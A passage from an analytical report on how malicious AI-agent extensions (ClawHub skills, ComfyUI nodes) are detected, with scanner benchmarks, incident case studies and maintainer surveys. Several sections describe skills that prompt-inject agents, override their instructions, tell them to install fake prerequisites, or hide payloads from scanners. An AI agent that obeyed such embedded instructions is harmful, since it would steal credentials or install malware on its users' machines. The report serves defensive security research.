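| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms among 4,000 benign skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Reputation | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Pattern rules | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Pattern rules | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with language model | Rules and model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
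| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | Rules and model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |

The scanners that use a language model found most of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged between 15% and 37% of the benign ones. The other scanners wrongly flagged fewer benign skills but missed most of the malicious ones.

Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks written in prose instructions than of attacks written in code. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions, while Cisco's pattern rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Guo and colleagues state in their abstract that even the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection, but in their detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of those attacks.

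Half of the skills in this benchmark are malicious, which makes precision much higher than it would be in a registry. If a registry had 10,000 skills and 100 were malicious, Sentry's scanner would catch 98 of the 100 at the benchmark's rates and wrongly flag about 2,320 of the other 9,900. Its precision would be about 4%, so a reviewer would read roughly 25 flagged skills for each malicious one.

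VirusTotal's precision in the same imagined registry would be about 69%, but that is probably too high. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so few of them could have been skills that VirusTotal flags. In the May snapshot, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub had marked clean. If all of those flags were wrong, its precision in the imagined registry would also be below 5%.

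VirusTotal's recall depends just as much on the sample. On the 703 skills from real registries alone, it caught 87.9%, four times its overall rate. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of those skills, most of which delivered malware by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials. A registry that judged it by recent attacks would rank it among the best scanners available, but it might do much worse against the next attack.

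Results for Cisco's scanner depend heavily on the test. Without its language model, it found 36% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. Truong-Le and colleagues tested it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, treating any skill with at least one alert as malicious. It found 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 benign ones. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, report that it caught 10 of 65 malicious skills (15%) and flagged none of 13 benign ones. SkillSpector caught 13 of the same 65. The researchers drew these skills from ones their own system had flagged, so the comparison favours their system.

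Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always help. In *MalSkillBench*, GPT-5.4-mini raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 36% to 93%. Truong-Le and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3 8B, and got slightly lower recall than without it (85%) and more false alarms (40 out of 60). The two studies used different alert thresholds, so their results are hard to compare directly, but a user who sees only the scanner's name learns little about how it will perform.

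The same team also tested how much running a skill in a sandbox improves detection. When the system's language models were given only the skill's contents, precision was 72% and recall was 68%. Adding the sandbox records raised these to 93% and 79% and cut false alarms from 21 to 5. Adding pattern-rule findings as well raised recall to 85% without adding false alarms. But with the rule findings and no sandbox records, the system missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills, twice as many as with the skill's contents alone.

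This is good evidence for sandbox testing, but the records included Claude's notes on what it had refused to do and why. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having another capable model read the skill, rather than from running anything. Separating the two effects would require a test in which Claude reads the skill but can't run anything.

The full system is also slow. Its language-model stage averaged 156 seconds per skill on eight high-end AI processors, not counting the sandbox run. One such system would need about four months to scan ClawHub's May snapshot. At five false alarms per 60 benign skills, it would still flag about 825 benign skills in the imagined registry of 10,000, along with 85 malicious ones.

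All three benchmarks test for malice. If a well-meant hook failed to block a dangerous command, they would still label the hook benign and score a scanner that passed it as correct.

### What false alarms cost a maintainer

*Scientific Agent Skills* describes a research library whose maintainers run Cisco's scanner over all 163 of its skills, with a language model switched on, and publish the results. Their August 2026 report lists 988 findings, of which 34 are critical. Of the critical findings, 28 came from three rules that flag any skill that reads an environment variable (a setting stored outside the program) and also contacts the network.

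Many programs send an API key to an online service to log in, much like the token-reading skill that Liu and colleagues describe. Someone has to check where the key goes to tell a normal login from theft.

The maintainers had investigated all 33 critical findings from a July scan and concluded that none was a real problem, but they had not yet investigated August's findings. They have an obvious interest in finding no problems, but Truong-Le and colleagues independently found the same kind of error. Their system labelled the library's research-lookup skill malicious, partly because the skill used its own API key. It also flagged an installation command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, which is a real but common risk. The system's report was inconsistent, because another finding described the same command as harmless.

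Warnings of this kind also appear to be weak evidence of malice in ClawHub's data. SkillSpector's warning about data exfiltration, or sending data out of the user's control, appeared on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones.

False alarms are an extra burden for developers of security tools, as Alfred and Bob found with their own hooks. The false alarms that Etteib and colleagues confirmed included some for skills that warn users about malware and some for the test files of a scanner that searches for exposed passwords.

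Reading all 988 findings would take 33 hours at two minutes each. Nearly half of them (449) concern combinations of skills, and the most common rule among these flags skills whose descriptions complement each other. The library's maintainers repeat the full scan at least every 30 days and whenever the scanner or its model changes, so they may have to repeat some of this reading. K-Dense, the company behind the library, can assign staff to the work, but a volunteer with one popular skill may have to choose between checking the warnings and fixing bugs. Even when a maintainer makes a security fix, the number of findings often stays the same, as it did for most of the commits Huang and colleagues examined.

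Ignoring the scanner would also be a mistake. In their review of the July results, the maintainers recorded one real problem, which they had already fixed. It was flagged by a different rule about data exfiltration, and someone who had learned to dismiss every such warning would probably have missed it.

### Are the scanners complementary or unreliable?

Koc and colleagues treat the disagreement among ClawHub's scanners as useful because each scanner examines a different part of a skill. If so, a registry should run all of them and take any flag seriously. The disagreement could instead mean that many of the flags are wrong, in which case adding scanners mostly adds work for reviewers.

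VirusTotal caught almost every skill that delivered known malware but few of those that stole credentials. Sentry's scanner caught 82% of the skills that stole credentials.

The five scanners on skills.sh fit the second reading better. They also work in different ways, but users see all their results as answers to the same question, whether the skill is safe. The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. When Holzbauer and colleagues took the surrounding project into account, almost none of the serious flags they examined still seemed to indicate malice.

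Guo and colleagues tested whether adding a package scanner and a prompt-injection filter to Sentry's scanner would help. When they accepted a flag from any of the three, the best combination did no better overall than Sentry alone. When they required all three to agree, false alarms fell below 2% of benign skills, but recall fell to about 36%. This is evidence against simply adding more tools, but the extra tools were designed for other kinds of software, and the researchers didn't try the more promising combination of VirusTotal with a language-model scanner.

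On present evidence, VirusTotal and the language-model scanners complement each other. This is much less clear for the 26,527 skills that only SkillSpector flagged, which make up 39% of ClawHub's May snapshot. A SkillSpector advisory doesn't accuse anyone of malice. But if a flag only means that a skill has powers worth knowing about, users and reviewers need another way to decide which of those skills to examine first.

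Human reviewers could settle much of this by judging random samples of skills without seeing the scanners' results. The samples would come from the skills that one scanner flagged, those that several flagged and the 31,853 that none flagged. Reviewing the skills that only SkillSpector flagged would show whether most have a real problem that the other scanners missed or whether those flags are mostly noise. The sample of unflagged skills would show how much all three scanners miss.

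It would be feasible to review a random sample of 400 skills from the SkillSpector-only group, which would give the share with real problems to within about five percentage points. Liu and colleagues' labellers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so at that rate each reviewer would need 100 to 200 hours. Koc and colleagues propose a human-labelled set that concentrates on disputed cases, but they describe it as a direction rather than a commitment. Their data already include some skills people have confirmed as malicious, although the first release omits those labels.

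Two researchers on Etteib's team examined 359 skills that the team's system had flagged. They confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious and 27 as false alarms, and classed another 80 as offensive security tools or as software with both good and bad uses. They couldn't agree on the remaining 121, about a third of the total. The team reports a precision of 83%, but this counts only the confirmed malicious skills and the false alarms.

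Asking several narrower questions would probably reduce these disputes. Two reviewers who can't agree on whether a skill is malicious may still agree on where it sends data and whether its description discloses this. Koc and colleagues suggest recording such points separately, along with the skill's permissions and how it handles passwords. For a safeguard, reviewers would also need to run it and record whether it blocks what its author claims.

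## What malicious uploads reveal about review

Attackers, rather than researchers building a benchmark, choose the malicious extensions uploaded to a registry, so real incidents test every check an extension passes, including the user's own. Public reports usually explain in detail how an attack worked but include much less about who noticed it, how long that took and how many people had installed the extension by then.

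### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), these skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own. The skills' instructions told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. In Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues traced more than 40 skills with a common pattern to one party that was generating them automatically.

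ClawHub had no working check on uploads at the time because its developers could not keep up with them. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates the campaign's first uploads to 27–29 January and Koi's audit to 1–2 February, so the campaign had run for less than a week by the time of the audit. Koi gives no download counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with significant download counts, but they warn that publishers can inflate these numbers.

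Koi sent ClawHub its full list for removal. When Snyk published its study on 5 February, eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available, and four of the eight had names on Koi's list. Unless somebody had uploaded those four again, ClawHub had not yet acted on Koi's report of them. OpenClaw's creator soon added a way for users to report skills, and VirusTotal scanning followed.

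Catching most of the campaign's skills would not have required an expert. The instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected archive from an unfamiliar GitHub account, which should worry any mildly suspicious reader. The password also kept scanners from looking inside the archive, so a person was better placed to catch this than a machine. Guo and colleagues found instructions to install a fake prerequisite in 607 of the 703 real malicious skills (86.3%) they collected from ClawHub.

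Two of the six skills outside the campaign were much harder to catch. They contained a working search tool for a prediction market, with one malicious line about 180 lines into the code. That line ran only when someone used the search. A reviewer who checked the installation steps and skimmed the rest would probably have approved both.

### After ClawHub began scanning

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, while VirusTotal and ClawScan were screening its skills. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

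Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for charting financial markets. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Both used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, which a human reader would have remembered. But the attackers had changed the server and the password-stealing program, which are the parts that a reputation check recognises. VirusTotal had caught nearly all the malware-delivering skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but most of those came from a few known campaigns.

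A third skill hid its malicious command in a text file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. The padding explains why the scanners missed the skill, but not why it stayed up for about two months after a public warning. ClawHub could also have held back any skill that its scanners couldn't read in full.

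The last two were financial schemes and contained no known malware for an antivirus engine to match. One, money-radar, recommended banks and brokerages, always with a link that earned its publisher a commission. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency to buy a token that the operator had arranged to buy first, at the lowest price. Some people would call money-radar aggressive advertising, so whether it counts as malicious depends partly on the registry's rules.

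It also fetched its product list from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after any review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depend on outside code or instructions that could change what the agent does.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

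### LLMVISION

ComfyUI's best-known malicious node, LLMVISION, appeared in 2024, before the company had a scanner. It let users call GPT-4 and Claude from inside ComfyUI, and an account named AppleBotzz published it on GitHub. Its list of required packages pointed to fake copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries, which stole browser passwords, so a reviewer who read only the node's own code would have missed the attack.

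vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) describes how a victim, a Reddit user, discovered the malicious node after installing it, seeing a wave of login attempts on their accounts and tracing the cause. vpnMentor confirmed the findings on 9 June.

At first it was unclear whether the tool's author was a criminal or another victim. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* quotes a notice on the tool's page saying that a group called NullBulge had compromised the project. SentinelLABS's *NullBulge* doubted this because the repository had never held harmless code. The difference matters for review because better account security would help against a hijacker but not against a malicious author.

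According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025), Ryan Kramer admitted posting a malicious AI art program himself in early 2024. The department doesn't name the program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies it as the ComfyUI extension. A Disney employee downloaded it that April or May, which suggests that it was public for weeks before anyone warned about it. MyNewsLA reports that a court later sentenced Kramer to one year and three months.

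Kramer admitted to at least three victims. He took about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from Disney's internal messaging system through one of them, so even an accurate download count would have been a poor measure of the harm. ComfyUI started planning its scanner after this incident.

### Ultralytics

In December 2024, someone slipped a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, a Python package that several popular custom nodes require, including the Impact Pack. No extension author was at fault. Even a perfect review of the Impact Pack's code would not have revealed the miner, because it was in a package that the node installs, and earlier versions of that package were clean.

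People who installed such a node while the bad versions were available could get the miner. ComfyUI says updating a node usually didn't update the package, which limited the damage, but it doesn't say how many people were affected. It thanked its community for detecting the problem quickly. It then updated ComfyUI-Manager, the program that installs custom nodes, to warn affected users and keep the package at 8.3.40, a safe version.

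ComfyUI Wiki's early report, *Mining Virus Found in ComfyUI Impact-Pack Plugin* (2024), wrongly blamed the Impact Pack and told users to delete it as well as the package. It also listed Windows as affected, but ComfyUI's analysis of the code found that the miner was downloaded only on Mac and Linux.

The check that failed here was part of the package's own release process. A node's author can reduce the risk by requiring one exact version that somebody has examined, but the node then misses later security fixes until the author changes the required version. The problem has recurred elsewhere. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a user on Python's forum describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models. The Python package index had already taken that release down.

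### Upscaler-4K

Of these cases, only Upscaler-4K was first detected by a registry's own check. An account named lonemilk uploaded two malicious node packs to the Comfy Registry between 17 and 19 October. On the afternoon of 21 October, ComfyUI's private scanner flagged suspicious code. A registry maintainer who goes by Dr.Lt.Data read the code that evening and confirmed it was malware, and the registry banned every version the same day.

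ComfyUI's post-mortem dates the attack on its registry to 2024 in the summary and 2025 in the timeline. The timeline is almost certainly right. ComfyUI's January 2025 security update named LLMVISION and Ultralytics as the past cases, and ComfyUI would be unlikely to leave out an attack on its own registry from three months earlier.

Nearly all of the four days passed before the flag, and the human review took a few hours. The 790 downloads happened before the ban. ComfyUI might have prevented most of them by holding new packs until a scan was complete, if the scanner already had the rule that eventually caught the packs.

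The ban may not have blocked every way to get lonemilk's pack. A reader commented under the post-mortem that the pack was still available through ComfyUI-Manager, and asked whether their own copy was out of date. In January 2025, ComfyUI had promised a way to disable malicious nodes remotely through the Manager. If the reader was right, people could still install a banned pack through it nine months later.

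### Cryptomining on exposed ComfyUI servers

In March 2026, an attacker used custom nodes to take over ComfyUI servers without tricking anyone into installing anything. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a program that searched for servers open to the internet, then checked them for custom nodes that run any Python code a user types in. If a server had none, the program tried to install one through ComfyUI-Manager.

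Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, found the attacker's files on 12 March, after an internal system flagged the machine that held them. It could see more than 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers. The attacker's records for one round of about 6,400 addresses list 624 live ComfyUI servers, 80 of which already had an exploitable node. They also list 97 successful attacks, most of them using a package that the attacker had put on GitHub and installed through the Manager. Some of the servers listed as vulnerable required a login when Censys checked, so the attacker's program may have overcounted, or their owners may have secured them later.

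The people who wrote the code-running nodes seem to have meant no harm. Such a node is useful on a private computer, and a reviewer could read every line and find that it matches its description exactly. As with pickle, the danger comes when strangers can reach the server.

More than a year earlier, ComfyUI had announced a ban on registry nodes that use eval and exec. A registry ban doesn't remove copies that people have already installed, and it could not have stopped a package that came straight from GitHub. Owners could have blocked the attack by requiring a login. The Manager has also had weaknesses. Doyensec's *ComfyUI Manager RCE via Custom Node Install* describes one, present before version 3.31, that let a stranger bypass the Manager's list of permitted nodes.

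### Why published rates of malicious skills differ

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 11.9%, and higher figures circulate. Besides Koi and Snyk, three research teams have published counts. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 ClawHub skills against OWASP's list of common risks in language-model applications. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which its researchers confirmed 400. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and counted only those that behaved maliciously.

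| Study | Catalogue and date | What counted as malicious | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, live skills, early February 2026 | Findings validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi's update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Koi's continued scanning | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, publicly available skills | "Likely malicious" under OWASP's list | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% |
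| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, all skills ever hosted, to 3 February 2026 | Flags confirmed by hand, with some unchecked | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | Flags confirmed by hand | 400 of about 150,000 | About 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

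Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, yet their results differed sixfold. Snyk's data included skills that ClawHub had already removed, so it should have contained nearly all of Koi's 341. If Koi was right about those, at least 8.6% of Snyk's 3,984 skills were malicious. Snyk's scanners raised a critical warning on 534 skills, or 13.4%, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they didn't have time to check every flag. The 76 malicious skills they confirmed are therefore a minimum, which is compatible with Koi's count.

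The matching 1.9% from *ClawdPwned* is probably a coincidence. Its sample is smaller than Koi's, so the team may have collected it a little earlier or after removals had begun. It also defines malicious skills differently. One of its examples, a skill called buy-anything, collects the user's card details and makes purchases. That is dangerous, but a shopping skill may need to do something similar. The abstract gives 92.4% as the share of malicious skills that disclose sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so the team presumably calculated it from a larger group.

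Liu, Chen and colleagues studied different catalogues, which index public GitHub repositories, and collected their data in January, before most of ClawHavoc. They also used a stricter test, which deliberately excluded careless code. Pattern rules and a language model narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, of which 762 did something suspicious in a sandbox. Two researchers reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

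Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. They judged 1.9% of these to be missed attacks. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired within the time limit. Counting only the missed attacks would raise the overall rate to about 0.24%. Also counting every dormant trigger as malicious, which is surely too harsh, would raise it to about 4.2%.

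A single prolific attacker can also change a rate greatly. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and without those the rate is 0.07%. Much of the gap between the highest and lowest figures comes from whether one campaign was in the catalogue when the skills were counted.

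Rates also change as people repeat them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites more than 800 malicious skills as roughly 20% of ClawHub. That rate may come from dividing a later count by an earlier total. Koi's 824 malicious skills would be about 21% of the 3,984 skills, including removed ones, that Snyk counted at the start of February, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills by the time Koi had counted 824. Unit 42 cites another early figure, about 17%, from the security company Bitdefender.

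Koi's 11.9% is probably the best estimate of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious on 1 February 2026, but it is a poor guide to the registry now. By the end of May, ClawHub's own system had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%, although those labels relied mostly on a language model's judgement. Users also don't pick skills at random, and Snyk's scanners raised no critical warnings on the 100 most used skills at skills.sh.

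### Undetected attacks and honest mistakes

These counts include only detected attacks. LLMVISION was discovered because its thief, or someone with the stolen passwords, tried to log in to a victim's accounts. A thief who hadn't done so might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The counts leave out attacks that scanners and hurried reviewers miss, so known cases probably make attackers look less skilful than they are.

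Companies that sell security products do much of the counting of malicious skills. Koi announced a tool for checking skills in the same article that reported ClawHavoc, and Snyk recommended its own scanner. Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's product among the products it offers customers. These companies benefit when the count is high and malice is defined broadly. But Koi published the names of all 341 skills it identified, so others can dispute its findings. It also carried out an audit that the registry had not.

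Some attackers imitate safeguards. Koi later found fake security-scanning skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a skill called AI Truthfulness Enforcer that posed as a safety tool while overriding the agent's instructions. Another malicious skill used Claude Code's hooks to monitor every action the agent took and send the results to outside servers. A hook that blocks dangerous commands needs much the same access, so installing one from a stranger is riskier than a user would expect from its label.

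Malicious skills are nevertheless a poor guide to the mistakes of honest authors. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 115 (73.2%) did something their descriptions gave no hint of, so comparing a skill's description with its behaviour is a good way to find attacks. But an honest author's blocking hook that misses some of what it should block could easily pass that comparison, and no security company would count it as a malicious upload.

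## What maintainers say about their time and capacity

A mistake in an extension stays there until somebody has the time and skill to find it. In recent surveys, many open-source maintainers say they are short of time and that AI has given them more to read. But nearly all of them work on established projects, and nobody seems to have asked people who write small AI extensions the same questions.

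### The Linux Foundation's 2026 survey

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many large open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about generative AI. Its announcement of 20 October 2026, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, reports that 59% of maintainers have seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated submissions.

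Both figures were higher for projects with more than 50 contributors, at 69% and 31%. The overall averages include those large projects, so the average for smaller ones must be below 25%. If a third of the estimates came from large projects, for example, the rest would average 22%.

Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, reports that 64% of maintainers on large projects said reviews now take longer. Their most common concern was burnout, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions, at 60%. That order is uncertain, because if 50 respondents maintained large projects, the gap would be one or two people. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that maintainers of smaller projects still worry most about quality.

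The 25% figure is an estimate by 111 people, not a count of pull requests. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. The questionnaire took 15 to 20 minutes, and the Linux Foundation offered a discount on its courses for completing it. Overworked maintainers might well have skipped it, and those angry about AI might have been keen to answer.

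It is also not quite clear what respondents were estimating. Carter, who heads the foundation's research, describes the submissions in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* as low-quality *and* AI-generated. Zorz describes them as low-quality *or* AI-generated, which would include good code that an AI wrote.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. Some of the reasons they gave were concrete, such as code that failed to build, but others were only an impression that the code looked like AI. The later decline might mean that slop is becoming rarer, or only that maintainers have stopped labelling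 it.

The contributors who answered the Linux Foundation's survey seem more careful than the people who send slop. Most of them disclose their use of AI at least sometimes, and about a fifth never do, whereas Vanderose found disclosure in only 14% of the flagged pull requests.

### The argument about review load

*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a more general argument by six authors, including Simson Garfinkel and Josiah Dykstra, who wrote for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in September 2026. They argue that AI has made code easy to write and submit, but the trusted contributors who decide what a project accepts still have to judge it. Better models may improve submissions, but a person still has to assess the added volume.

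The last step depends on people continuing to assess contributions themselves. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey already use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. If these tools become reliable enough, the review load could fall even as submissions keep rising.

The ACM paper also notes that money is spread unevenly. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The paper adds that data on AI's effects across open source are hard to collect because each project governs itself. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* says review time often rises faster than the number of maintainers. It gives no figure, although GitHub holds the records of most of the reviews.

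### Paid and unpaid maintainers

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, surveyed maintainers about money and security in 2024. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Of all respondents, 44% were unpaid and would have liked some pay, and 16% were unpaid and didn't want any.

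Paid maintainers were more likely to follow every security practice that Tidelift highlighted:

| Practice | Paid maintainers | Unpaid maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% |
| Static code analysis | 75% | 59% |
| Fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |
| Plan for disclosing vulnerabilities | 66% | 43% |
| Code review with several reviewers | 53% | 27% |
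| Signed releases with a record of their origin | 50% | 28% |

These differences don't show that pay caused the practices. Companies are more likely to pay people who work on large, important projects, and those projects are more likely to have a second reviewer anyway. Suppose that 70% of large projects and 10% of small ones use several reviewers, whether or not anyone pays the maintainer. If 72% of paid maintainers and 28% of unpaid ones work on large projects, the shares with several reviewers would be:

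Paid: 0.72 × 70% + 0.28 × 10% ≈ 53%

Unpaid: 0.28 × 70% + 0.72 × 10% ≈ 27%

The invented numbers reproduce Tidelift's result even though pay has no effect in the example. Companies may also prefer to pay maintainers who already have good habits, and maintainers with paying customers have more reason to say in a survey that they follow good practice.

Pay probably helps with some of these practices. One person with a free afternoon can set up static analysis or write a disclosure plan. But paying a lone author doesn't supply the other people needed for multi-person code review. A better test would follow similar projects over time, some with new funding and some without.

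Tidelift found that maintainers spent 11% of their time on security in 2024, up from 4% in 2021. For someone who gives a project five hours a week, 11% is 33 minutes. These figures are best read as historical because they predate the recent growth in AI contributions. A newer comparison of paid and unpaid maintainers is hard to find, and the Linux Foundation's headline results compare projects by size.

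### curl's security reports

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described in unusual detail how AI changed the security reports it receives. In 2025, he and six other volunteers received 181 reports, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). That is about one every two days.

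Many reports from that period were false. Stenberg (2026) goes through one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk on 6 October. It described a crash in a function that doesn't exist and included an invented record of a debugging session. A maintainer has to check such details against the code before rejecting the report, and Stenberg describes the strain of doing this many times a day.

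On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding security flaws, and left HackerOne, the platform it had used for reports. Zorz reports in the article on large projects that by April, Stenberg said slop security reports had stopped and the project was getting more and more good ones, almost all written with the help of AI.

The timing suggests that the bounty encouraged people to send in guesses. But AI models were also improving, which would have made reports more accurate anyway, so curl's experience can't show how much difference ending the payments made.

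Accurate reports also create work for maintainers. Stenberg finds that AI is good at spotting bugs but still poor at judging whether they are security problems, and people who run the same tools send the same findings. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

If each report took between four hours and two working days, 181 reports in a year would take roughly 720 to 2,900 hours. The upper figure is more than a full-time job for one person, and it doesn't include time for writing new code. The load could be higher now, as Stenberg's slides describe a rate of reports that doesn't slow down.

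He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, and a sensible team would probably review the most serious findings first. Even so, the example shows that one person can create months of work for another with an inexpensive scan.

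Stenberg has seen the surge at curl only in vulnerability reports, not in ordinary issues or pull requests. This differs from what many maintainers told the Linux Foundation, so even large projects don't all have the same problem. He lists curl and 27 other projects as overloaded with security reports. The list includes Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, but no AI extensions.

### How far this applies to small extensions

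A small extension may get no security reports at all. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 100 MCP server projects on GitHub and found 25 published security advisories and 147 issues that mentioned security or vulnerabilities. The total of 172 is lower than the number of reports curl received in 2025 alone. At least 75 of the projects had no advisory, though some may have received private reports that never led to one. The study selected projects by their GitHub stars, and less popular servers presumably receive even fewer reports.

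The maintainer of a small community-built server may have plenty of time to assess a report but never receive one. Without reports or a second maintainer, they have little way of learning about flaws in their code, and more time to review other people's submissions wouldn't help them much.

Some small projects do have a queue of pull requests. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling writes that he manages more than 300 projects, many of them niche, and has seen more slop pull requests. But with that many projects, he is probably better known than most extension authors. A smaller example is cc-safe-setup, the package of safety hooks with 79 open pull requests, though the total doesn't show whether strangers, bots or the maintainer opened them.

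The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of servers on GitHub, found that 40% of its pull requests came from AI bots, according to a headline on FeedBagel's *AI-generated code flood overwhelms volunteer open-source maintainers, driving burnout and departures*. This example is closer to extensions, but many of those pull requests presumably just ask to add a server to the list, which takes much less reading than a change to a server's code.

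The surveys about MCP mostly reached people in companies. Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders at large enterprises in December 2025 for its *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), all with significant control over AI spending. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* describes a survey by the software company Zuplo of nearly 100 technical leaders, some of whom provide servers. Neither sample represents people who write small servers in their spare time.

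*Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to interviews with extension authors. The researchers interviewed 20 people at eight internet and financial companies, including Huawei and HSBC, for 90 to 120 minutes each. At least 14 worked on the server side. The interviewees complained about coordinating components and tracing faults across them. But they all worked in teams of six or more, so they had colleagues who could read their code.

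CNCF (2026), a survey of maintainers, received answers from 133 people on nearly 100 cloud-software projects, most of them established. No published survey or interview study seems to cover independent developers of MCP servers, agent skills or ComfyUI nodes, so it is unknown how many hours they spend on upkeep, whether anyone else reads their code, or why they stop.

Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* cites an older, undated edition of Tidelift's survey in which 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were other priorities (54%) and loss of interest (51%), ahead of burnout (44%). Those two reasons might also explain why most skills change so little after their first weeks. Tools for sorting pull requests won't help an author who has lost interest, but that author might hand the project to someone else or mark it as abandoned.

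To learn about maintainers' time and capacity, researchers would have to sample extension authors from a registry, since a foundation's newsletter is unlikely to reach them. The sample would also need to include people who have abandoned their extensions, who are probably the least likely to reply.

### Whether AI tools reduce the work

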